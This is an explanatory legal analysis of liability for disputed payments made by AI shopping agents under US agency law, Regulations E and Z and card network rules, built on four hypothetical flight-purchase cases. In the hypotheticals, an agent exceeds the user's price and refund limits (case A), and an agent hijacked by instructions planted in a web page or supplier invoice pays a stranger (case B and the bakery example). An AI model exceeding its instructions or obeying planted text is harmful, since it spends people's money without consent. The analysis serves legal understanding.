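# Who bears the loss when a payment by an AI agent is disputed

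## What is disputed when an AI agent pays

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out a series of steps for a user. Those steps can include spending the user's money. OpenAI released an early consumer agent, Operator, in January 2025. It could order groceries and book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser (Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2026). Mastercard and Visa also launched payment services for AI agents in 2025.

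Some users later say that they never agreed to a payment their AI agent made. The loss might then fall on the user, the user's bank, the merchant, or the company that offered the agent. The law firm Fenwick, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, names several of these candidates and finds no clear answer in existing US federal and state law. The first question under payment law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom is usually whether the payer authorised the payment. Legislators had in mind people who pay for themselves, lend a card to a relative or lose it to a thief. The question is harder to answer when the payer gave a general instruction and software decided the details. Even a clear legal answer may put the loss on a party that could not have prevented the mistake.

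### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a refundable flight under $400. The company that offers the agent to the user is the agent provider, whether or not it also built the underlying model. The agent searches several sites, compares fares and fills in the checkout page, as the law firm Freshfields describes in *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026). It then submits the user's card details to the airline, which is the merchant.

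The airline passes the details to its acquirer, the bank or processor that serves it. The acquirer sends a request across the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the user the card. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that there is enough credit or money behind it and that the payment does not look like fraud. It replies within seconds. Card companies call a positive reply an "authorisation", but lawyers use the same word for the payer's consent. The issuer's approval covers only the card and the account, and is no evidence of what the user wanted.

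At this point no money has moved. The acquirer later submits the final amount (clearing), the issuer pays the acquirer through the network (settlement), and the acquirer pays the airline. If the user paid by credit card, the issuer uses its own money and the user repays it later. A debit card payment comes out of the user's own account, so a user who disputes it is asking for that money back.

A successful card dispute can end in a chargeback, which reverses the payment through the card network and takes the money back from the merchant's side. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) regard chargebacks as an existing way to undo an AI agent's mistaken purchase. A chargeback refunds the user, but the merchant may have done nothing except fill the order, as when an airline sells a ticket that the agent bought by mistake.

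When a payment comes straight from a bank account, the user's bank sends the money to the payee's bank, with no card network and no chargeback.

The agent provider is a new party to the payment, and its only contract may be with the user. The user can therefore have two separate disputes over the same $400, one with the bank and one with the agent provider. The law firm Goodwin distinguishes these disputes in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* and considers the one with the provider more uncertain under US law.

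### How the agent gets at the money

In the crudest method, the user gives the agent a bank login, and the agent signs in and clicks as the user would. The bank sees the right password and a session that may or may not look odd. It can't tell from the login what the user asked for, or whether the user asked for anything. The payments news site PYMNTS reports in *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) that large US banks have begun to detect and block such agents.

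A user can instead store a card with the agent provider or the merchant. The issuer then sees the merchant, the amount and the time, as in any online purchase. A newer version replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that only that agent can use and on which the user can set spending limits. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses tokens. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a cryptographic signature that lets a merchant check that the agent is genuine, as the Atlanta Fed explained in *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Payments* (2025). Spending limits allow a token to carry some of the user's instruction into the payment system. A $400 cap would block a $900 ticket at checkout but allow a non-refundable one at $390, because the cap applies to the price and not to the fare conditions.

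The third method is a licensed payment interface. Under the EU and UK rules known as open banking, a bank must accept payment orders from licensed firms that act with the customer's consent, and an AI agent can send its orders through such a firm. The bank sees which firm sent the order, who will receive the money and how much, so it knows more about the sender than it would with a shared password. It does not see the conversation between the user and the agent.

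Freshfields also describes a prepaid wallet from which the agent can spend without asking the user each time. This limits the possible loss to the wallet's balance, but it does not establish whether the user wanted a given purchase.

A bank may know exactly what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper allowed. Bankers discussed this problem at an industry conference in November 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). The bank's usual warning signs also become less reliable. Freshfields points out that fraud systems treat a rapid burst of payment requests as a sign of a compromised account, but an AI agent can produce such a burst while doing what its user wants.

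### Four disputes over one flight

The same request, a refundable flight under $400, can lead to four quite different disputes.

- Case A: the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $900.
- Case B: an outsider has planted instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agent follows them and pays a stranger. An agent in this condition is a hijacked agent.
- Case C: a thief steals the user's payment credentials from the agent provider and spends with them.
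- Case D: the agent buys a refundable ticket for $380, as the user asked. The user later denies having asked.

In all four cases, the bank receives the same complaint, "I did not agree to this", about a payment made with valid credentials, but it does not receive the facts that distinguish the cases. For the overpriced ticket and the denied one, those facts are in the user's conversation with the agent. For the hijacked agent, they are on a web page that may have changed since, and for the theft, they are on the agent provider's servers.

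The cases also differ in who could have prevented the problem. In case A the user could have set a cap, and the agent provider could have made the agent stop and ask before it exceeded the stated price. The airline could have done very little. In case B the provider is probably best placed to make the agent resist planted instructions, though a bank might catch a payment to an unfamiliar payee. The theft in case C happened on systems that only the provider controls. Case D involves no faulty payment, but a good record would have helped.

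### The right credentials and the payer's consent

Authentication is the technical check that the right credentials were used, while authorisation is the payer's consent to the payment. Suppose a man lends his neighbour a bank card and PIN to buy milk, and the neighbour buys whisky. The payment passed authentication, but the card terminal cannot check whether the man authorised it.

The credentials are valid in case C too, although the user consented to nothing. In case B, the hijacked agent would even pass an identity check, because it is the user's real agent. *Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis of the European position by the law firm Osborne Clarke, separates confirming which agent sent the request from verifying what its mandate allows it to buy. The firm expects disputes to depend on whether the user consented to the particular payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can show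 it afterwards.

EU and UK law requires strong customer authentication, which is unusually strict. The payer must pass two independent checks, drawn from what they know (a PIN), have (a phone) or are (a fingerprint). Freshfields observes that the traditional version assumes a person will enter the PIN or respond to the phone prompt. One workaround is a token, limited in time and scope, showing that the user passed the checks earlier. The user then passes the checks when delegating the purchase rather than when the payment is made, and may not yet know the airline or the price. That user has agreed to something much less specific than a user who taps "confirm" under a price of $900.

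### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Agency law has long dealt with people who spend other people's money. Its standard summary in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Courts often rely on it, although it is not legislation. It defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so.

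Actual authority is the power that the principal really gave the agent. An agent has actual authority to act if, at the time, it reasonably believes from the principal's words and conduct (the principal's "manifestations") that the principal wants the act done. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone told to send a document overnight for no more than $100. Hiring a courier for $95 is within that authority. If the person spends $150 without good reason to think the principal would accept it, that person personally owes the extra $50.

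Instructions are never complete, so actual authority includes implied authority, the power to do what the principal's words or conduct imply. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a boss who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, says it is urgent, and picks up the phone. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over others at $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do that, given the urgency and the lack of further direction.

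Many real disputes over AI agents will probably concern implied terms. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight which meets every condition the user stated, but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user can argue that a usable connection was an implied condition. Case A is easier because the user stated both the price limit and the refund condition.

Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. For example, a company might give an employee the title and business cards of a vice-president but privately forbid the employee to sign large contracts. If the employee signs one anyway, the contract can bind the company, because the supplier had no reason to know of the private limit. The airline in case A might similarly argue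 that the user let the agent shop with the user's name and card, and that nobody told the airline about the $400. The argument fails against the user in case C, who did nothing to suggest to any merchant that the thief had permission.

Consent can also come afterwards, through ratification. Ratification is "the affirmance of a prior act done by another" (American Law Institute, *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency*, 2018). The act then counts as if an agent with actual authority had done it. If an assistant books the boss into a $900 hotel room without permission, and the boss sees the bill and decides to keep the room, the boss has ratified the booking. The model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, requires a conscious decision to approve the act with full knowledge of the relevant events. In case A, a user who notices the $900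 fare and knowingly keeps the ticket has probably ratified the purchase, but a user who never opened the confirmation email has not.

### Why software fits these words badly

Each of these definitions assumes that the agent is a person, and software is not a person in law. A comment in the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", incapable of being either principal or agent. The comment includes the words "at present", and Kolt notes that it cites a single article and none of the earlier scholarship on the other side. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer, for example, has argued that agency law is well suited to software agents because it already deals with agents who have discretion and depart from their instructions. Others, including Anthony Bellia, argue that the relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognisable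 as agency. According to Kolt, the apparent consensus is that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law.

Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is unclear whose belief a court should examine when the agent is a program. The court could ask how a reasonable person would have understood the instruction. It could also treat the agent provider as the real agent, since the provider is a company and so a legal person, although Desai and Riedl expect the provider's terms of service to disclaim perfect operation. Or it could apply the Restatement's comment literally and treat the $900 ticket as the user's own purchase, made with a defective tool.

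Apparent authority is hard to apply when the merchant doesn't know an agent is involved. An airline that sees an ordinary browser session thinks it is selling to the user in person, so it has no belief about an agent. The Restatement's rule on estoppel may fit better. Under that rule, a person who carelessly leads others to believe that a transaction is on that person's account can be liable to someone who justifiably relied on that belief.

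Desai and Riedl stress that agency law disciplines agents through penalties, which have no effect on software. An agent's liability also compensates people for their losses. A human travel agent who bought the $900 ticket against instructions could owe the user the $500 above the limit, and a merchant who suffered a loss could sue the travel agent for claiming authority the agent did not have. An AI agent cannot owe money, so the user, the airline, a bank or the agent provider has to bear the $500, and agency law offers little help in choosing among them. Its terms still matter in practice, because US credit card law defines unauthorised use by reference to actual, implied and apparent authority.

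### Who loses when nobody can prove anything

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the facts cannot be established. In Case D, the agent bought a refundable ticket for $380, as the user had asked, but the user now denies making the request. The agent provider kept no log of the conversation, and the bank can show only that the token was valid. If whoever decides the dispute finds the two stories equally believable, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

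When the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof decides who bears the loss. In an ordinary civil dispute, the side with the burden must show that its version is more likely than not, so it loses at even odds. The user therefore gets the $380 back if the bank must prove that the user authorised the payment, but pays for the ticket if the user must prove the opposite.

A record would settle most such cases, but the agent provider is often the party best able to keep one, and it may not be involved in the dispute between user and bank. Goodwin considers a checkbox or voice prompt insufficient and wants evidence of what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and on what conditions. Osborne Clarke would add the limits in force, any extra authentication and every action the agent took. Several companies hope to supply this evidence with mandates, which are cryptographically signed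 records of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

Without such records, if the bank has the burden of proof, a dishonest user in case D can recover the price of a ticket they actually ordered. Putting the burden on the user would also harm honest people, such as the theft victim in case C, who has no documents either and would have to prove that a conversation with the agent never took place.

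## Bank account payments in the United States: Regulation E

When an AI agent pays from a US consumer's bank account, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 usually determines who bears a disputed loss. Congress passed the Act because the use of computers to move money had left the rights of consumers and banks "undefined", according to *§ 1693. Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* of the U.S. Code. Regulation E contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, maintains the regulation and publishes official comments on its meaning.

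Regulation E covers debit cards, transfers between bank accounts, payment apps and most prepaid cards, as long as the account is mainly for personal or household use. Credit cards have separate rules. If a payment counts as an "unauthorized" transfer, a user who reports it promptly loses at most $50. If it doesn't, the user usually bears the whole amount. For the $900 ticket in case A, whether the payment counts as unauthorized therefore makes a difference of at least $850 to a user who reports it promptly.

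### What makes a transfer unauthorised

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, an unauthorised transfer is one that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit.

Under Regulation E, a transfer can be unauthorised only if a "person" other than the user initiated it. A "person" is a human being or an organisation, such as a company. A transfer that the user personally sends does not qualify, even if a con artist tricked the user into sending it. Software is neither a human being nor an organisation, so it is unclear whether a transfer initiated by an AI agent qualifies.

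The condition on authority helps consumers because only actual authority counts. A bank cannot win by showing that the airline reasonably believed the agent was allowed to spend $900. In case A, the agent exceeded a limit the user had stated. But where the user gave no instruction on a point, as in Goodwin's example of the one-hour connection, the bank can argue that the agent had implied authority to choose.

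"No benefit" may be the harder condition. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026), written for banks, describes an AI tool that spends a customer's money on 260 chicken nuggets. Lande expects a dispute over whether such a customer benefited. In case A, a user who takes the $900 flight has plainly benefited. If the user can't travel that day, the non-refundable ticket is useless, and it would be odd to call it a benefit. Regulation E treats the whole $900 transfer as either unauthorised or not, whereas a human travel agent might owe only the $500 above the limit.

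### Handing over the means to pay

A transfer that otherwise meets the definition of an unauthorized transfer is excluded if the consumer "furnished" an access device to the person who made it. An access device is a card, code or other means the consumer can use to start a transfer. Under the official comment, a consumer who gives someone, such as a family member or co-worker, the device and permission to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission. Someone who lends a colleague a debit card to withdraw $40 therefore bears the whole loss if the colleague takes $400. This is sensible when the bank had no way to learn of the $40 limit and the cardholder chose the colleague.

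The exclusion ends when the consumer tells the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. Later withdrawals by the colleague are then unauthorised, even if the colleague still has the card. The consumer can give this notice by phone, according to the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. This gives users of AI agents little protection, because an agent can spend $900 before its user contacts the bank, and notice does not affect transfers already made. A user who disconnects the agent in its own app has notified the agent provider, but perhaps not the bank.

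The exclusion requires only that the consumer furnished the device, while the comment describes a consumer who also gave permission to make transfers. If a user shares a bank login so that an agent can track spending, and the agent pays a bill without being asked, the bank would rely on the text of the exclusion. The user would cite the comment and argue that, unlike the person who lent the card, they never gave permission to make payments.

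Under another official comment, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device through fraud or robbery. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a compliance aid for banks, a consumer whom a caller tricks into revealing a login has not furnished it. The same reasoning should cover a fake AI agent built to collect passwords. Lande raises the broader possibility that a customer might claim to have given card details to a genuine agent on the false premise that it would not buy 260 of the same item. That claim requires deception, and a malfunction alone is not fraud, though a provider that advertised a spending limit it knew did not work would be in a weaker position.

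### Three readings for an AI agent

Lawyers disagree about how much of this applies to software. Goodwin has little doubt that a user who gives credentials to someone else, whether a person or an AI agent, is responsible to the bank for the resulting payments until the bank receives notice, unless the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, calls the application of the furnishing exclusion to AI agents "unclear, at best" in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). Its members would save money if Goodwin were right, which makes the association's doubt somewhat more credible.

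The simplest reading is that the agent is a tool, like a browser, and the user initiated every payment it made. The definition of "person" supports this, as does the Restatement comment that treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Regulation E also covers payments that a consumer sets up once and that then run automatically, such as a monthly bill payment, and nobody would say that another person initiated those. But the consumer chose the payee and the schedule of the bill payment, whereas an AI agent may choose both. The agent also runs on the servers of a company that can quickly change its behaviour, so if it is a tool, it is at least as much the company's as the user's.

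That objection leads to the reading that most clearly favours banks, in which the agent provider initiates the transfer. A company is a "person" and the user gave it the access device, so the comment about the co-worker applies almost word for word. But the comment assumes a delegate whom the consumer knows. People can judge whether a cousin is reliable with a debit card, but they have no comparable way to judge a model that may behave differently next month.

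This reading may also be too broad. Many people store a debit card with an online shop. If that counts as furnishing, a shop that charges $900 for a $90 order has not made an unauthorised transfer, and the customer would need another ground for complaint. A bank could answer that an agent has discretion over what to buy, while the shop may charge only the agreed price. But the colleague who was supposed to withdraw exactly $40 had no discretion either, and the cardholder is still liable under the comment.

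The user loses in case A under both readings, so the choice between them makes little difference there. It matters more when the user wants to stop the agent. If the provider is a person to whom the user furnished the card, the user can make later payments unauthorised by notifying the bank. If the agent is only the user's tool, there is no other person whose authority the user could withdraw.

When an agent is hijacked, as in case B, the outsider who planted the instructions may be the one who initiated the transfer. The outsider is a person, had no authority, and received nothing from the user voluntarily. The CFPB's FAQs treat a debit card transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and makes the transfer with its mobile wallet. This is a close parallel because the fraudster never held the card and sent the order through the consumer's own device, much as an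 outsider can send one through an agent by planting text on a web page. This reading is compatible with treating the agent as a tool, since the phone is also a tool.

The best reply compares the agent provider to a co-worker who holds the user's card. If a swindler persuades the co-worker to pay a false invoice, the user bears the loss, because the user furnished the card and the co-worker made the payment. If the comparison holds, the user should also bear the loss when an agent is deceived. The reply is strongest when the web page contains a lie that a person might also have believed, such as a fake discount. It is weaker when the page contains hidden commands that the agent carries out, because the agent is then more like the hacked phone than the deceived co-worker. Under the current texts, the user probably bears the loss from an agent's ordinary mistakes, but has the stronger argument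 when an outsider has taken control of the agent.

### Whether a user "furnishes" a token

A user who gives an agent a bank password has clearly furnished an access device, and often far more access than the job needs. PYMNTS reported that panellists at the November 2026 conference raised this problem, saying that an agent assigned to buy one thing can gain access to much more of the account.

Tokens are a less clear case. Regulation E defines an access device as something that "may be used by the consumer", but the user cannot type a token that works only for the agent into a checkout page. The user also did not hand the token over, since a bank or card network created it and sent it to the agent provider. A bank would answer that the user asked for the token and uses it through the agent. It could add that the Act refers to a "card, code, or other means of access" and does not require that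 the consumer be able to use it directly. These arguments are probably good enough. Rejecting them would also give banks a reason to refuse tokens, which are safer than passwords.

The user has a stronger claim if the token carried a spending limit. Suppose the user set a $400 cap and the bank's system failed to enforce it, so the $900 payment went through. The user furnished the means to spend only $400 and, unlike the person who lent the card, told the bank about the limit. The user could also argue that the transfer was "incorrect", another kind of error that Regulation E requires banks to fix and that Lande lists among banks' possible liabilities. That argument is weak without a cap, because the bank transferred the exact amount in the order it received.

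### What the bank has to prove

In a lawsuit over an allegedly unauthorised transfer, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorised, according to the U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability*. If it cannot, it must prove that it met the conditions for holding the consumer liable for any of the loss, which include giving the required disclosures. Lande's suggestion that consumers will have to show they received no benefit is hard to reconcile with this rule.

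The furnishing exclusion makes the bank's burden of proof lighter than it seems. In case D, the bank may have a record that the user connected the card to the agent. If connecting the card counts as furnishing it to the provider, the bank does not have to prove what the user asked for. Both the dishonest user in case D and an honest user whose agent misread the request would then lose the dispute.

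If the agent logged in with the user's password, the bank may not know that an agent was involved. It can show that someone entered the right password, which is evidence of authentication, but a court might or might not infer from it that the user consented.

### How much the user can lose

When a transfer is unauthorised, the user's share depends on how quickly the user speaks up.

- A user who reports the loss or theft of an access device within two business days of learning about it pays at most $50.
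- A user who reports later than that pays at most $500. The bank can charge for transfers after the two days only if it establishes that prompt notice would have prevented them.
- A user who fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it has no cap on losses from later transfers. Here too the bank must show that timely notice would have prevented them.

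The CFPB's official comments on § 1005.6 confirm that more than one of these limits can apply to the same theft. Suppose a thief steals a user's bank password from an agent provider, and the user learns of it on Monday 1 June. The thief takes $200 on 2 June, $700 on 10 June and $1,200 on 5 September. On 30 June the bank sends a statement showing the June transfers, so the 60 days end on 29 August. The bank can show that an earlier call would have stopped the later transfers.

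| Day the user calls the bank | Total stolen | User bears | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | $200 | $50 | $150 |
| 12 June | $900 | $500 | $400 |
| 8 September | $2,100 | $1,700 | $400 |

A user who calls on 12 June owes $500, because the $50 for the first two business days and the $700 taken afterwards total $750, which is above the $500 cap. By 8 September the user owes that $500 plus all of the $1,200 that the thief took after the 60 days. The two-day period begins only when the user learns of the theft, so customers do not lose any of that time if an agent provider does not tell them about a break-in.

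Regulation E's liability limits do not protect a user who gave the access device to the person who spent the money. That user can bear the loss of the full account balance, however quickly they call the bank.

### Investigations and careless users

A complaint to the bank, by phone or in writing, starts the bank's duty to investigate. The bank usually has ten business days to reach a preliminary decision, which it can extend under certain conditions, and 45 days to reach a final one, according to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026). A bank that takes longer than the initial period generally has to credit the disputed money provisionally. After investigating, it has three business days to report the result and one business day to correct any error it found.

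According to the CFPB's FAQs, the bank may not wait for a police report or send the user to the merchant before it starts investigating. By the same logic, it could not wait for the user to obtain a log from the agent provider, even though the log may be the best evidence available. The investigation must also be reasonable. The CFPB once found against a bank that summarily rejected disputes because the customer had dealt with the same merchant before. A bank that rejected every dispute from customers who had ever connected an AI agent might also fail this requirement.

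McKenzie's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* describes the bank in these disputes as prosecutor, defendant and judge at once. McKenzie, who once worked for the card processor Stripe, attributes banks' behaviour largely to whether they can recover the money from someone else. In a debit card dispute, the bank can usually pass the loss back towards the merchant. But the bank must use its own funds to refund a transfer over Zelle, the instant payment service that large US banks own, and McKenzie argues that banks therefore look hard for reasons to refuse. A bank would have the same incentive if an AI agent paid straight from a customer's account, and the furnishing exclusion would give it a reason to refuse.

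Under Regulation E, a user's carelessness does not increase their liability. Someone who writes a PIN on the back of a debit card has the same protection against theft as someone who memorises it. A user who gives an AI agent a vague instruction, or ignores a security warning, therefore does not owe more for having done so. However, the official comment on negligence refers back to the comment on delegates. Read together, the two comments oddly mean that a user who carefully researched an AI agent before handing over a card may get nothing back, even though the user who wrote down the PIN gets most of the money back.

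### Contract terms cannot take these rights away

In November 2026, Wells Fargo appeared to try to settle the matter in its account terms when it told customers that they were responsible for their AI agents (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). However, section 1693l of the Act prevents any agreement from waiving a right that the Act confers. The CFPB's FAQs apply this to terms that remove protection from customers who have shared account information with a third party, so a bank cannot rely on such a term. A contract can give customers more protection than the regulation does but not less, as *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, also explains.

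A contract term that makes customers responsible for their AI agents' mistakes may still describe the law correctly. If connecting an agent counts as furnishing an access device, customers were already responsible for those mistakes and the term adds nothing. If it doesn't, the term is void. In either case the term cannot improve the bank's legal position, although it will deter some customers from complaining.

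The ban on waivers covers agreements between a consumer and "any other person", so it applies to an agent provider's terms of service. A provider cannot use those terms to make users give up their rights against the bank or to escape duties that the Act places on the provider itself.

### When an agent provider has a bank's duties

A New York enforcement attorney has argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. Regulation E might already make them bear it in some cases, because it covers more than banks. The Federal Reserve noted in 2001 that Congress had told it to extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's responsibilities to companies that offer payment services but don't hold consumers' accounts.

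Regulation E applies most clearly when the agent spends from a wallet that holds the user's money. A company that holds a consumer's account is a "financial institution" under the regulation and has the same duties as a bank to investigate errors and limit the consumer's losses. A wallet that only stores card numbers is not an account.

A company can also qualify if it issues an access device and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. The CFPB's example is a mobile wallet that lets the consumer start debit card payments from an account at another institution. OBA's *Reg E FAQs*, from a bankers' association, list an app login as an example of an access device. An agent's login looks similar, since the user signs in, asks for a flight, and money leaves the account. The provider would argue that it sells an assistant and that the bank issued the card, which is a good argument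 if the agent only types the card number into an airline's checkout page.

If a company issues its own access device and has no agreement with the user's bank about it, most of the bank's duties pass to the company. The CFPB's *§ 1005.14 Electronic fund transfer service provider not holding consumer's account* makes the company liable for unauthorised transfers above the user's own share of the loss. The user gets four business days instead of two to report a lost or stolen card, and 90 days instead of 60 to report unauthorised transfers on a statement. The bank only has to provide statements, help with investigations and honour certain payments.

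Debit card payments usually fall outside § 1005.14, because the CFPB regards the card network's rules as an agreement between the agent provider and the bank. For those payments, if the provider is a financial institution, both the provider and the bank have full duties to the user. The section matters more for agents that draw money through the automated clearing house (ACH), the US system for batches of bank transfers, because ACH rules alone do not generally count as such an agreement.

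If the agent provider is a financial institution, a user could also make the speculative argument that the $900 ticket was the provider's own error and ask for a correction. The Act separates errors by a financial institution from unauthorised transfers, and under an official comment consumers are not liable for erroneous transfers by the institution's employees. The argument would require extending that rule from employees to software. If it succeeded, the loss would fall on the company that built the shopping service and could have made the agent stop at $400.

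### The four cases

Suppose each user paid by debit card or directly from a bank account, reported the problem immediately, and used an agent whose provider is not a financial institution.

| Case | Who probably bears the loss, as between user and bank | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| A: $900 non-refundable ticket | The user, for the full $900 | The bank failed to enforce a cap, or a court refuses to treat connecting an agent as furnishing |
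| B: hijacked agent pays a stranger | The bank, above $50 at most | A court compares the agent to a deceived co-worker |
| C: theft from the agent provider | The bank, above $50 at most | The user reports late |
| D: user denies ordering a $380 ticket | The user, if the bank can prove the order or the furnishing | The bank has no record of either |

The outcome is most certain in Case C. The CFPB's examples of unauthorised transfers include one made by a hacker who stole the consumer's account details from a merchant or other company the consumer had shared them with. The bank that refunds the user had no control over the provider's servers, but it would need a contract, the card network's rules or some other law to recover the money from anyone else. A bank that refunds the victim of a hijacked agent is in the same position.

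In case A, liability under Regulation E does not depend on whether the user or the agent provider could more easily have prevented the purchase. If the bank wins, the user must bring a separate claim against the provider, under their contract or general law, for an amount that rarely justifies hiring a lawyer.

### Little guidance so far

The CFPB appears to have issued no rule or guidance on AI agents in 2026. In January the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal regulators had published nothing specific and had given no sign of doing so soon. The CFPB's agenda from the same month contained three new preliminary projects. The one on Regulation E concerned prepaid accounts, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The agency had spent the previous year cutting back. It withdrew nearly 70 guidance documents, according to its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025).

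In June 2026 Representative Bill Foster questioned whether there was enough "legal certainty" about what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong, in an exchange that the Bank Policy Institute published as *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that by December regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on AI agents were unfair. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits to test the existing statutes. Until a court or the CFPB rules on whether connecting an agent is furnishing, each bank will have to decide the question itself when a customer disputes a payment.

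### Business accounts and wire transfers

Businesses have none of these protections, because Regulation E covers only accounts that are mainly for personal, family or household use. The Act also excludes most wire transfers, including those sent by consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form, governs both.

Goodwin explains that under Article 4A, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if the customer never authorised it.

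Suppose a bakery lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The bakery and its bank have agreed that every order needs a code from a registered device, and the agent can read the codes. Someone plants instructions in a supplier's invoice, and the agent sends $20,000 to a stranger. If the account belonged to a consumer, the bank would have to prove that the transfer was authorised. The bakery's bank can win by proving that it checked the code and acted in good faith, as long as the procedure was commercially reasonable. The bakery might argue that a procedure software can complete alone was never commercially reasonable, but it would be safer to insist, before signing the agreement, that a person approve any payment to a new payee.

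## Card payments: Regulation Z and the card networks' dispute rules

The bakery whose agent sent $20,000 to a stranger would have been far better protected if the agent had paid by credit card. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which implements it, cap a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. The cap protects businesses as well as consumers. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, only an organisation with ten or more employee cards from the same issuer can agree to waive the cap.

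Regulation Z determines how much of a disputed charge the issuer can collect from the cardholder. The card networks' rules determine whether the issuer can pass the loss on to the merchant. Those rules also cover debit cards, so a debit card user can benefit from a chargeback, but the user's rights against the bank come only from Regulation E.

### When the use of a credit card is unauthorised

Use of a credit card is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder uses it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. The cardholder then owes the lesser of $50 and the amount taken before the issuer learned of the problem. As in Regulation E, whoever uses the card must be a "person", so the same doubt arises about whether software counts. If the agent's user takes the $900 flight, they have benefited under either regulation.

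Online, the cardholder usually owes nothing. An issuer can collect the $50 only if it provided a way to identify the cardholder, and under the CFPB's official comments, a card number does not count, even with the expiry date and security code. Some newer agent payments require a fingerprint or face scan on the user's phone. That might count as identification, which would allow the issuer to collect the $50.

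Slow reporting also costs a credit card user much less. In the earlier example, a thief stole a bank password from an agent provider and took $2,100, and the user who called in September bore $1,700. If the thief had stolen a credit card number instead, that user would normally have borne nothing. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* compares the two regulations from the issuers' side and finds Regulation Z's limits much broader.

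An issuer that sues to collect must prove that the use was authorised or, failing that, that it met the conditions for charging the $50, according to FindLaw's *§ 1643. Liability of holder of credit card*. When Crestar Bank sued a customer over a balance of $4,231.76, the D.C. Court of Appeals ruled for the customer because the bank had proved neither. Regulation E puts a similar burden on banks, but credit card users have a practical advantage because they still have the money and can refuse to pay, so the issuer has to sue. A user whose bank account is already empty has to sue to get the money back.

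An issuer that wants to hold the user liable must first conduct a reasonable investigation. The CFPB suggests comparing the purchase with the user's usual spending, the delivery address and the places where the user normally shops. An AI agent can pass all of these checks while buying the wrong thing, because it shops in the user's name and sends the goods to the user's home. The CFPB also suggests a more useful step, which is to ask what the user knows about whoever used the card and about that person's authority. The issuer may not reject a claim merely because the user ignores this request. But it may reasonably end the investigation if it has no other way to learn the facts, so a user who withholds the agent's log could lose the dispute.

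### Apparent authority and what the merchant knew

Under Regulation E, only actual authority makes a payment authorized, but a user who furnished the access device loses protection even without it. Regulation Z's definition of unauthorized use has no furnishing exclusion, but it does take apparent authority into account. What the merchant knew can therefore matter for a credit card payment, although it is irrelevant under Regulation E.

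An official comment narrows the difference. Like Regulation E, it makes cardholders liable when a co-worker with permission to use the card exceeds that permission. If an AI agent is like a co-worker, the user in case A owes the full $900. Goodwin also thinks the credit card standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority.

However, under another comment, state law determines whether authority exists. Rogers (2004) decided a federal appeal that was mainly about what creates apparent authority to use a credit card. Under general agency law, a merchant can't rely on authority that it knows the agent doesn't have. Suppose the airline receives a signed mandate showing that the user set a limit of $400, but charges $900 anyway. The airline could not reasonably believe that the user had agreed, so the user would have a good argument that the charge was unauthorised. The issuer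 would still cite the comment about co-workers, and no court seems to have decided which comment prevails for an AI agent.

If the user's argument succeeds, showing merchants more of the user's instructions will move some losses away from users. That would make sense for the $900 ticket, because an airline that can see the limit can easily refuse the order.

Regulations E and Z also differ when a user gives an agent access only to track spending and the agent makes a payment. Under Regulation E, the user may bear the loss just because they gave the agent access. The Regulation Z comment on credit cards applies only if the user also gave the agent permission to make credit transactions.

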